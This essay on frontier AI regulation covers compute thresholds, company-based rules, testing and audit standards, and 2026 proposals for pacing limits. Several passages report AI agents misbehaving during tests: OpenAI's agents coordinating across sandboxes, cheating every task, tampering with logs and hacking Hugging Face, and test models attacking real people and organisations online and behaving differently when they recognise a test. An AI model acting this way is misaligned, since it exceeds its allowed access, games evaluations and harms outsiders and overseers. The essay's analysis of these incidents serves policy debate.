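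One experiment supports the critic. When developers fix a security flaw in open software, the fix is often public for a while before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 used such fixes to the Firefox browser to identify the underlying flaws and write working attacks for six releases.

### Can a model do harm before release?

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The break-in is the strongest evidence since 2023 for rules that start before deployment. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their findings.

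OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should have kept it from reaching the others. From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 of them nevertheless communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. While doing this, they hacked Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

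No customer had misused the model, and no one had stolen its weights. A law about the use of AI in hospitals or banks would not have applied, and neither would a rule that took effect only when a company released a model. The incident is hard to reconcile with Jeremy Howard's claim, in his critique of the paper, that developing a model cannot cause harm by itself. It also strengthens the case for supervising development, though not necessarily for licensing it.

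The incident is also awkward for the paper, because OpenAI's agents did this during a test of a dangerous capability, and the safety standards that Anderljung and colleagues propose are based on such tests. Testing may become more dangerous as models become more capable. A rule requiring companies to test for hacking skills would have to specify how securely they must do it, or it could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. This was again a crime against one company, far smaller than the disasters in the authors' definition of a frontier model.

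### Does the conclusion follow?

The three premises, if true, show that rules on use will miss some serious harms, but they don't show that rules on development would catch those harms.

The first premise also makes these models hard to regulate. If dangerous abilities are hard to predict and detect, a developer who tests conscientiously may still miss them, and a regulator who approves the tests will miss them too. Anderljung and colleagues say one of their main uncertainties is how well anyone can identify such risks in advance. They propose continuing to assess a model after release. This works when the developer can still change or withdraw the model, which is a large part of why they want developers to be more cautious about publishing the weights of frontier models.

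The speed at which models spread also makes them hard to regulate. Most of the leading open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, and American or British rules on development do not bind their developers. The authors foresaw that AI companies might move to places with weaker rules. They suggested that a country could regulate which models people there may use, since companies want to serve those customers. Hospitals would obey such a rule, but it would not stop a gang that has downloaded the weights.

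Rules on the leading developers could still give defenders more time. Anderljung and colleagues compare restraint over open release to security researchers keeping quiet about a flaw until the software's maker can repair it. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models similarly, as a few months in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can prepare. On this view, regulation can help without stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading for ever, as long as the regulator knows about them early and defenders use the time before they spread.

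How much that is worth depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers, which the authors also left open. They noted in 2023 that AI might help defenders more, provided they found and repaired flaws faster than attackers could exploit them. The NCSC's finding that basic security stops nearly all attacks suggests that governments could prevent much of today's harm without regulating AI developers at all. But David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture and a co-author of its November post, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

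## Which models would the rules cover?

Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities". They count a capability as sufficiently dangerous if it could cause significant physical harm or disrupt key functions of society on a global scale, through misuse or accident. They give four examples: helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each recipient, hacking well enough to cause a catastrophe, and evading human control through deception. They concede that it isn't clear where to draw the line.

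The bar is high because the rules would apply before any harm occurred. In an appendix on legal definitions, the authors say they want to regulate only models that could do harm too serious for later remedies to be enough. For example, a court can order a company to compensate people for a faulty product, but compensation would do little to repair the harm from an engineered pandemic.

They chose "could" rather than "do" because many of the practices they recommend, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, take place before anyone knows whether a model has them. If the rules covered only models already known to be dangerous, a developer could avoid them by not testing. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) likewise argue that any law whose coverage depends on a model's dangerous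 properties would give developers a reason not to investigate those properties or disclose what they found.

But "could" is broad, since nobody can prove that a large model lacks a dangerous skill. The appendix is stricter, requiring "good reason to believe" that a model could have one. The authors thought evidence for this would be hard to get before training, so they proposed that regulators assume the next generation of state-of-the-art models could be dangerous enough to regulate. Although the authors defined frontier models by their danger, regulators would therefore have identified them, at least at first, by how advanced they were.

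"Frontier AI Regulation" excludes narrow models from its definition of frontier AI, even dangerous ones such as systems that predict how toxic a compound is or how virulent a pathogen is. The developer of such a system intends the harm or can at least foresee it, so the developer is easier to hold liable, and more specific laws are a better fit. "Frontier AI Regulation" describes filling any gaps in those laws as urgent. A general model that someone could fine-tune to be severely dangerous in one narrow field still counts as frontier AI.

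The argument from intent applies better to some narrow models than to others. "Frontier AI Regulation" cites an experiment in which researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. The system produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. A company that builds such a system to find medicines does not intend harm, and it may not foresee the harm until somebody runs the experiment.

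### Two meanings of "frontier"

Some of the authors preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad AI capabilities. A regulator could apply this definition by, for example, covering any model trained with more compute than the models already in use. This would avoid the main difficulty with the definition the group adopted, which is that someone must first judge whether a model is dangerous.

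Helen Toner and Tim Fist favoured this alternative after a series of workshops in the summer of 2023. The Center for a New American Security and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted the workshops, which included both sceptics and supporters of frontier regulation. Toner worked at CSET and sat on the board of OpenAI's non-profit. Fist was one of the July paper's 24 authors, so at least one of them said publicly that he thought another definition more workable.

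Toner and Fist point out that a definition based on risk departs from the ordinary sense of "frontier", because over time it would include models far behind the state of the art. If the word refers to the leading edge, a regulator still has to decide how far behind the leaders a model can be and still count. A "thin" frontier contains only models of unprecedented capability or scale, while a "thicker" one also includes some systems slightly behind them. The best open-weight models of 2026, roughly three or four months behind the leaders, would fall outside a thin frontier and probably inside a thicker one.

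Which models the rules cover depends on whether "frontier" means dangerous or leading. Suppose a company trains the first model that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, which would be covered under either definition. Two years later it is well behind the best models, and a dozen smaller companies can build one as capable. If the rules are for dangerous models, they should cover all of these until society has a better defence against nerve agents, but rules for leading models would cover none of them.

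The choice also determines which way a compute threshold should move. A threshold based on danger has to fall as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to build a model with a given dangerous skill, while one based on the leading edge has to rise whenever the leading developers use more compute. People who complain that a fixed threshold will soon cover too many models are usually thinking of the leading edge, and those who complain that it will miss dangerous ones are thinking of the risk.

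Toner and Fist chose the leading edge because they wanted the first rules to help governments understand how the most advanced models were developing. Covering a model that turns out to be harmless doesn't matter much for that purpose, but it matters more if the rules are expensive to follow, as a licensing system might be.

In *The harms of terminology* (2024), Gina Helfrich objects to the term "frontier AI" and would drop the word "frontier" altogether because of its association with colonial conquest. A regulator who accepted this criticism of the label would still have to decide which models to cover.

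### How could a law draw the line?

Anderljung and colleagues say that their definition is too imprecise for a regulation. A good legal definition covers neither too much nor too little, is easy to apply without expert knowledge, and can cope with technical change. The authors add that a company must be able to tell before training a model whether the rules will cover it. The rules might apply to development, so a test of the finished model's capabilities would come too late.

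Three parts of the definition need work. One is "foundation model", which depends on how broad a model's training data is and how wide a range of tasks it can do. Many datasets fall somewhere between a huge collection of web pages, which is broad, and a set of weather records, which is not. A regulator could instead list particular designs, such as large language models, or particular behaviour, such as competently answering questions on many topics.

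"Frontier AI Regulation" suggests that an expert regulator could keep a list of "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" and revise it as people learn more. The authors warn that such a list wouldn't tell a company which training runs the rules cover, and that it might be too rigid for the pace of AI. Regulators might also keep adding to it until it burdened harmless work. Legislators could limit such additions by setting out what the regulator must consider, such as the probability and scale of the harm a system would add. The authors expect such estimates to be extremely difficult and contentious.

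The hardest part of the definition is the word "could", because there was no reliable way to predict a planned model's abilities. For that reason, "Frontier AI Regulation" described some options but made no firm recommendation.

A fixed compute threshold is the simplest way to decide which models the rules cover. Any foundation model trained with more than, for example, 10^26 FLOP would count as potentially dangerous. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they start training, and a company that can afford such a run can probably also afford to comply with the rules. The drawback is that the same amount of compute yields a more capable model each year, so models below the threshold become steadily more likely to be dangerous.

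"Frontier AI Regulation" therefore considers a compute threshold that falls over time. Many dollar amounts in American law rise automatically with a consumer price index. The threshold could similarly fall by a formula based on how well new models do on standard tests, though the paper does not provide one.

Another option is to compare each new model with the most capable one found to have no dangerous capabilities. A model expected to perform worse than that one presumably won't have them either, so the rules need apply only to models expected to perform better. This threshold would rise as regulators learned more, and fewer models would need regulation.

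It is hard to predict which of two models will be better, though. A new model might use less compute and data than one known to be safe, but a more efficient algorithm. A regulator would have to separate trivial differences from risky ones, using information that companies guard closely. The paper argues elsewhere that nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything it might do, so a model "known to be safe" would be one in which nobody had yet found a danger.

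### What was 10^26 FLOP for?

The number appears in the appendix as both a threshold and an exemption. The threshold would bring every foundation model above it under the rules, while the exemption would only exclude the models below it and leave open which larger ones to cover.

The authors expected any definition to cover too much, and wanted broad, clear exemptions for models with "no reasonable probability" of being dangerous. They suggested an initial blanket exemption for models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, or roughly $100 million of compute at 2023 prices. This would reassure small companies and academics, whose models they thought would add very little to the overall risk. They wrote "(say)" before the figure and called the exemption "initial", so the threshold was an example and was meant to be temporary. The 10^26 figure later appeared in the US executive order of October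 2023 and in state legislation, where it is harder to change.

"Frontier AI Regulation" also describes a loophole. One developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold, and publish the weights. Another could then train the model further with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The total would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither developer would have carried out a training run above the threshold. A law could count the cumulative total and hold the second developer responsible, but this would help little if that developer were anonymous or abroad.

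"Frontier AI Regulation" suggests that this loophole could be closed by setting minimal requirements for releasing models that used a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, some duties would begin at 10^25 or 10^24. At the same 2023 prices, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million, so the lower figure would bring in some of the small developers the exemption was supposed to leave alone.

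### How quickly does a fixed threshold go out of date?

Suppose that in 2023 a developer needed 10^26 FLOP to train a model with some dangerous skill. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If so, the compute needed for the same result falls to a sixth each year. After three years it would be 10^26 / 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

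| Year | Compute needed if efficiency improves sixfold a year | Cost of that compute at 2023 prices | Compute needed if efficiency improves threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | 10^26 FLOP |
| 2024 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | $17 million | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2025 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $2.8 million | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2026 | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | $460,000 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

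The result depends heavily on the rate, as the last column shows. The calculation assumes that the rate stayed the same for all three years and that the developer knows the best methods, some of which leading companies keep secret. It also assumes that an average from many tests applies to this particular skill, but skill at making weapons might improve faster or more slowly than skill at school mathematics. The costs cover only the compute for one successful run, not salaries, data or failed attempts. Even at the slower rate, though, a model with the dangerous skill would be far below the 2023 exemption by 2026.

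On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of the models used much less than that and that outsiders have generally overestimated the company's compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

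These were among the most capable models in the world, and the exemption suggested in 2023 would have left them out if a government had adopted it unchanged. The figures show that by 2026 the threshold was failing on both definitions of frontier AI, because it missed models that might be dangerous and some that were advancing the state of the art. They don't measure the 216-fold fall in the example, because the Claude models of 2026 can do far more than any model of 2023.

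"Most" allows for exceptions, and these may be the models that matter most. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about three times that amount, and that even with the better methods of 2026 a developer would need roughly 10^26 FLOP to match it. If this outsider's estimate is right, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP still covers the very largest models.

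Pho (2026) reported that California's first AI safety law did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to IT之家, McCandlish blames the law's reliance on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic called that threshold a starting point when it supported the law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. This makes the recommendation more credible, although the claim of greater efficiency is also flattering to Anthropic. The effect of the change might not last long. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress, less than half the time that had passed since the 2023 paper.

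### Is compute still a useful filter?

Sara Hooker, one of the paper's 24 authors, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024) that compute thresholds as governments had implemented them were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that a threshold assumes people can predict which abilities appear at which scale. The 2023 paper's own premise that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably is therefore a reason to doubt the round-number threshold it suggested.

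Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and would use it as a first filter rather than the only basis for deciding what a developer must do. The developer of a model above the threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the results would inform any further measures. They think compute is the best available first filter because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can check it.

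Hooker's objection is weaker against a threshold used as a filter than against a rule that treats every model above the threshold as dangerous. A filter that catches too many models wastes some effort, but later tests can clear the harmless ones. If it misses a model, nobody tests that model. A regulator who accepts Heim and Koessler's argument should therefore set the threshold low and keep lowering it, even though this means more paperwork for smaller companies. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is hard to defend with their argument in 2026.

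Developers can also try to stay under a threshold. Toner and Fist compare this to people splitting large sums into smaller ones to avoid an American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000. They suggest combining compute with other criteria, such as test scores, the money or energy spent on development, or the number of users. A law could start with a narrow definition and add models that meet the other criteria, or start with a broad one and let companies show that they deserve an exemption. Either way, Toner and Fist want the regulator to have the power to update the criteria.

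Counting compute has become harder too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering by using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the approaches that earn a reward. Models like o1 do better when they use more computing power on each question, and a training threshold doesn't count that computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding although it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

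Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a law would have to answer. When a company uses an existing model to write training examples for a new one, does the compute for writing them count? If a run fails and the company restarts it from a saved copy, does the compute used for the lost work count? If a large, regulated model discovers a much better algorithm, and the company uses it to train a powerful model with very little compute, do the rules cover the new model? Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions can be answered, but they worry that American states will answer them differently and that companies will exploit the differences.

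In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, pretraining loss, which is a model's error at predicting text after the first and broadest stage of training. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he wants AI companies to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and to pass each limit only when they are better able to understand and monitor their models. The limits would be voluntary, but a law could also use loss. Loss would have an advantage over compute, because it falls when a better algorithm makes a model more accurate.

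Loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Radar Digital reported that three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored much worse on the index, at 137 against 149. The index scores come from tests with different settings, so small gaps may not mean much. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic would combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new AI they do.

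Tests of finished models are closer to what regulators care about, but a company cannot run them on a model it hasn't trained yet. This difficulty led Anderljung and colleagues to turn to compute as a criterion.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by basing coverage on a company's spending. Their illustrative wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. The firms at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and a legislator with no technical training can keep track of which firms they are.

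Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than drug manufacturing, because the safety of a widely used model depends on constant monitoring by its developer. A safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it fails, so American law regulates many financial institutions as institutions. It makes sense to regulate each drug individually because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

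Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a new training method and use it to build its own model, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Two models that are harmless separately might be dangerous together, for instance if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other, much weaker, contains the knowledge needed to make a pathogen. A company-wide rule could cover all of these. It could also require regular reports on dangerous capabilities, without anyone having to decide when an updated model becomes a new one.

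A company might split itself up so that no part spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that such a split would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

Their proposal deals well with the problem Kaplan's figures show. Anthropic and OpenAI would almost certainly both be above the spending threshold, however efficiently they trained any one model. The proposal is also fairly close to the definition some of the 2023 authors preferred, since it covers developers who are trying to advance the frontier and doesn't require anyone to prove that a model is dangerous.

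It does much less about dangerous models from smaller developers. In the worked example, three years of progress cut the cost of a dangerous training run from $100 million to less than $500,000, and a company could do many such runs without spending close to $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge the gap and say they have no very good answer. If dangerous capabilities spread that widely, they think strict limits on who may possess powerful models might be necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about defence, and want society to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models.

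## What would developers have to do?

If the rules covered a model, its developer would have to assess the model's risks, let outside experts examine it, release it only in ways that suited those risks, and keep checking it afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues called these four standards an initial set. They thought the same standards would suit other foundation models, largely because work on standards specific to frontier models had barely begun. They expected the standards for frontier models to become stricter and more precise.

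### Testing the model

The developer would test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design a new biochemical weapon or persuade someone to commit a crime. It would do this both during training and immediately after. Training can take several months, and developers commonly save copies of a model along the way. By testing these copies, they can catch a dangerous skill before further training strengthens it or someone steals the model. In 2023 these tests were largely improvised. Specialists chose a behaviour they didn't want and tried to get the model to produce it, a practice called red-teaming.

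Anderljung and colleagues wanted tests that give comparable results for different models, depend less on the tester's judgement, and strongly indicate whether a model has the capability being tested. They also wanted the tests to be safe to run, in a simulated or closed-off environment if necessary.

The developer would also assess controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. The authors expected this to be harder. A developer might measure how often the model makes things up, or whether it still refuses harmful requests when someone tries to trick it. It should also check for worse failures that are harder to spot, such as a model deceiving its testers about what it can do. Studying a model's internal workings could help. For example, a model may be able to manipulate people through their beliefs if it internally represents what a user believes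 and this affects what it tells the user is true.

A capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm above what it would be without the model. Suppose researchers give 100 novices a harmless task that resembles one step in making a weapon. If 20 succeed with a search engine alone and 22 succeed when they also have the model, the model adds little, even if its answers look alarming. If 60 succeed with the model, it adds a lot. Anderljung and colleagues note that OpenAI judged GPT-4's risks this way. They would also consider society's defences, so the same model could become less risky as those defences improved.

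The rule is sensible for a single model, but each release changes what people can do without the next one. Ten models could each add a little, and together add as much as one model that no regulator would have allowed. A developer could also defend a release by pointing to a rival's equally capable model. A regulator could deal with this by measuring every model against the same fixed date, which the authors don't suggest. (Open-source advocates make a similar comparison in their "marginal risk" argument.)

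### Letting outsiders examine it

Anderljung and colleagues wanted outside auditors and red-teamers to check the developer's work, particularly before release. These examiners would need experience with the latest models, because finding everything a model can do takes skill. They would also need enough time and money, and access to the features that customers will get. The authors worried that a shallow audit would give false assurance. They wanted the findings to reach the public or a regulator, with some protection for trade secrets and dangerous details. Developers often update models after release, so outsiders would need a quick way to assess large changes before they took effect.

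In November 2023, three of the authors and seven other researchers published *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith et al., 2023), which lists six requirements for outside scrutiny under the acronym ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. The July paper already contained most of these. The clearest addition is the searching attitude, which presumably means that examiners should actively look for problems instead of working through a checklist. The follow-up also puts more weight on accountability, arguing that developers alone should not decide how to train, release and use models that affect everyone.

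### From unrestricted release to no release

The assessment would place a model at one of four risk levels.

The first version answers primary-school and some secondary-school biology questions. It is extremely unlikely to help anyone cause a disaster, even after substantial fine-tuning, so the frontier rules would not limit its release. The company could publish the weights, though other AI laws would still apply.

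The second version reads and summarises scientific papers as well as a person can, but doesn't produce new insights. Testers find no severe risk but can't rule out that someone will make the model more dangerous, perhaps by building it into a larger system. The company may release it while keeping the weights away from high-risk groups and watching for such changes. If a set period (the authors suggest 12 months) passes without clear evidence of severe risk, the model can move down to the lowest level.

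The third version helps scientists develop vaccines, but the same knowledge would let it predict which pathogens could escape the immunity vaccines provide. The company could still offer this version for beneficial work, but would have to check who its customers were, restrict fine-tuning, ban some applications and monitor use closely. It would also have to test whether these safeguards worked.

The fourth version can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic on the scale of COVID and order its manufacture without human help. If the company can't be confident enough that it has reduced that risk, it must not release the model, and it should protect the model from theft and consider deleting it. Any further experiments would need close consultation with independent safety experts, and perhaps a regulator's approval.

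A model can change level after release. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a lighter version of the assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. If the company found that customers had connected the second version to tools that let it do much more advanced biology, it would move the model up a level and add safeguards. It would also collect incident reports and be ready to withdraw the model at short notice. The authors warn against using a model where sudden withdrawal would be dangerous, which might rule out using it to run an emergency ward, for example.

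Most frontier models would probably start at the second level, because the paper's argument about unexpected capabilities implies that testers can rarely rule out severe risk. A 12-month watch looks long in 2026, when open-weight models are only a few months behind the leaders. Another developer might publish an equally capable model before the watch ended. Because the rule compares a model's risk with what people could do without it, the first company's model would then count as less dangerous, although the public would be no safer.

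### The survey of 51 experts

Anderljung and colleagues support these practices by citing a survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to judge 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, and 51 replied. AGI labs are companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks.

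In the survey, 98% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that the companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, and commission outside audits and red-teaming. The July paper also reports that 93% wanted developers to pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The lowest level of agreement it quotes is 84%, for giving independent researchers API access to released models.

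This is weaker support than the percentages suggest. The researchers chose whom to invite, and 45% of those people didn't reply. Two of the researchers, Anderljung and Schuett, also helped write the July paper. Some of the results must rest on fewer than 51 answers, since no whole number of people out of 51 comes to 93%. The larger problem is that respondents were saying what companies should do, and someone can favour outside audits without wanting a law that requires them. The headline figures also don't show how much delay or expense the respondents would have accepted. The survey is still reasonable evidence that the practices were uncontroversial among experts the researchers regarded as leading figures.

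### Practices for the most capable models

Anderljung and colleagues also describe practices that might suit only frontier models. Like Shevlane and colleagues, they would have a developer forecast a model's abilities from smaller versions before training it. If the forecast was worrying, the developer could test more often during training or wait until it had met certain safety and security milestones. It would use the best available methods to keep the model from becoming deceptive and to protect the weights from theft. It might also set up an internal audit team to check whether its risk controls worked.

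Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, as Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

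"Frontier AI Regulation" also recommends that developers avoid large jumps in capability. A standard could limit how much more compute a new model may use than the largest model known to be safe, with an adjustment for better algorithms. Suppose the largest safe model took 10^25 FLOP and the standard allowed a fourfold increase. If training had since become twice as efficient, the next run could use only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be equivalent to 4 × 10^25 FLOP with the older algorithms.

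### The 2026 proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on the limits and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

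Both proposals make the next step depend on evidence of safety. The 2023 version compares a new model with an earlier safe one, while the 2026 version compares AI with people and would let a company continue only if its safeguards had kept up. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin points out, they don't say where to set that limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

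OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure, another way of expressing pretraining loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next token, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's measurements so that developers could begin to compare their progress, even though this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

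An agreement would need to come quickly because pretraining loss is now falling faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expects "further transformative capabilities" when it reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. If that range is on the same scale, OpenAI's models would take about seven weeks to cross it at the new rate, compared with about 11 months at the old rate.

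Kaplan points out that a limit on pretraining loss would not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Such a limit would not have stopped that increase. The 2023 authors' compute multiplier might have done better if regulators had counted the compute used for reinforcement learning. Kaplan also warns that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train models, which might make the next step larger.

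He also considers the measure easy to game. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, and point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, and so could stay within the limit. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development.

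Comparing companies is difficult even if nobody cheats. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If a model gives the correct word a one-in-16 chance and the word is a single token, the perplexity is 16. If the word is instead two tokens, each given a one-in-four chance, the perplexity is 4, although the model is no better at predicting the word. Companies could correct for this by measuring loss over the same stretch of text instead of per token.

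### How well can developers meet the standards today?

Testing for hacking skills has proved hard to do safely. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to its statement in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. Neither of the two models involved was on sale in the configuration that the institute tested, as Dunton reported in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026). The institute had turned off the safeguards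 against hacking, and says no harm resulted.

Anthropic found four other incidents in hacking tests that a single outside partner had built. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Counting the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests, hacking tests by three organisations have reached the real world. The 2023 requirement that tests be safe to run was a good one, and the industry does not yet meet it reliably.

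A harder problem is that some models recognise tests. Suppose a new model attacks less often than an older one in a test like the institute's, but more often writes that it is being tested. It may behave better in general, or only when it recognises a test, and evaluators cannot tell which from the lower attack rate alone.

Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of when they are being evaluated, and current methods of checking alignment to become less reliable. This is a bigger problem for tests of controllability than for tests of capability, because a model that behaves well during a test may behave differently elsewhere, while one that breaks into a computer during a test is clearly able to do so.

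In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that no AI company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His claim includes his own employer, which makes it more credible. Developers can carry out many of the proposed practices, but they can't yet show with confidence that a highly capable model is controllable. This uncertainty also affects release decisions, because the third risk level requires safeguards that the developer has rigorously tested.

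Outside examiners now get much better access than they did in 2023, but the public may not see what they find. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk and describe the important gaps. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern if faster progress is itself a risk. But the redactions mean that readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

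Anthropic plans to go further and place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company promises them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams and says they will verify safety practices and report incidents. That would meet ASPIRE's access requirement unusually well. Independence is harder to achieve while outside evaluators need the company's permission to enter and, as in METR's case, to publish their evidence.

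## How would governments see what developers do and enforce the rules?

If the law gave outside evaluators or a regulator a right of access, evaluators would not depend on a company's goodwill. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to act in stages. Governments could start at once on standards and on collecting information, which would also help with the harms of existing AI systems. Stricter measures such as licences would come later, if the risks justified them. They wrote mainly with the United States in mind and did not say which agency, new or existing, should do the work.

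### Who would write the standards?

Companies would first try out safety practices with civil society and academics. The practices that worked could become national standards, then international ones, and eventually law. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the process to include at least AI ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives. Others could respond to public consultations, as they already can when American agencies work on privacy or cybersecurity.

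Building law on standards has precedents. Under the European Union's "New Approach" to product safety, adopted in the 1980s, a law might require a product to be sufficiently robust, and technical standards define what that means. Experts can then revise the details without waiting for legislators. But this also gives whoever writes the standards a lot of power, which is a reason to be somewhat uneasy about letting companies go first.

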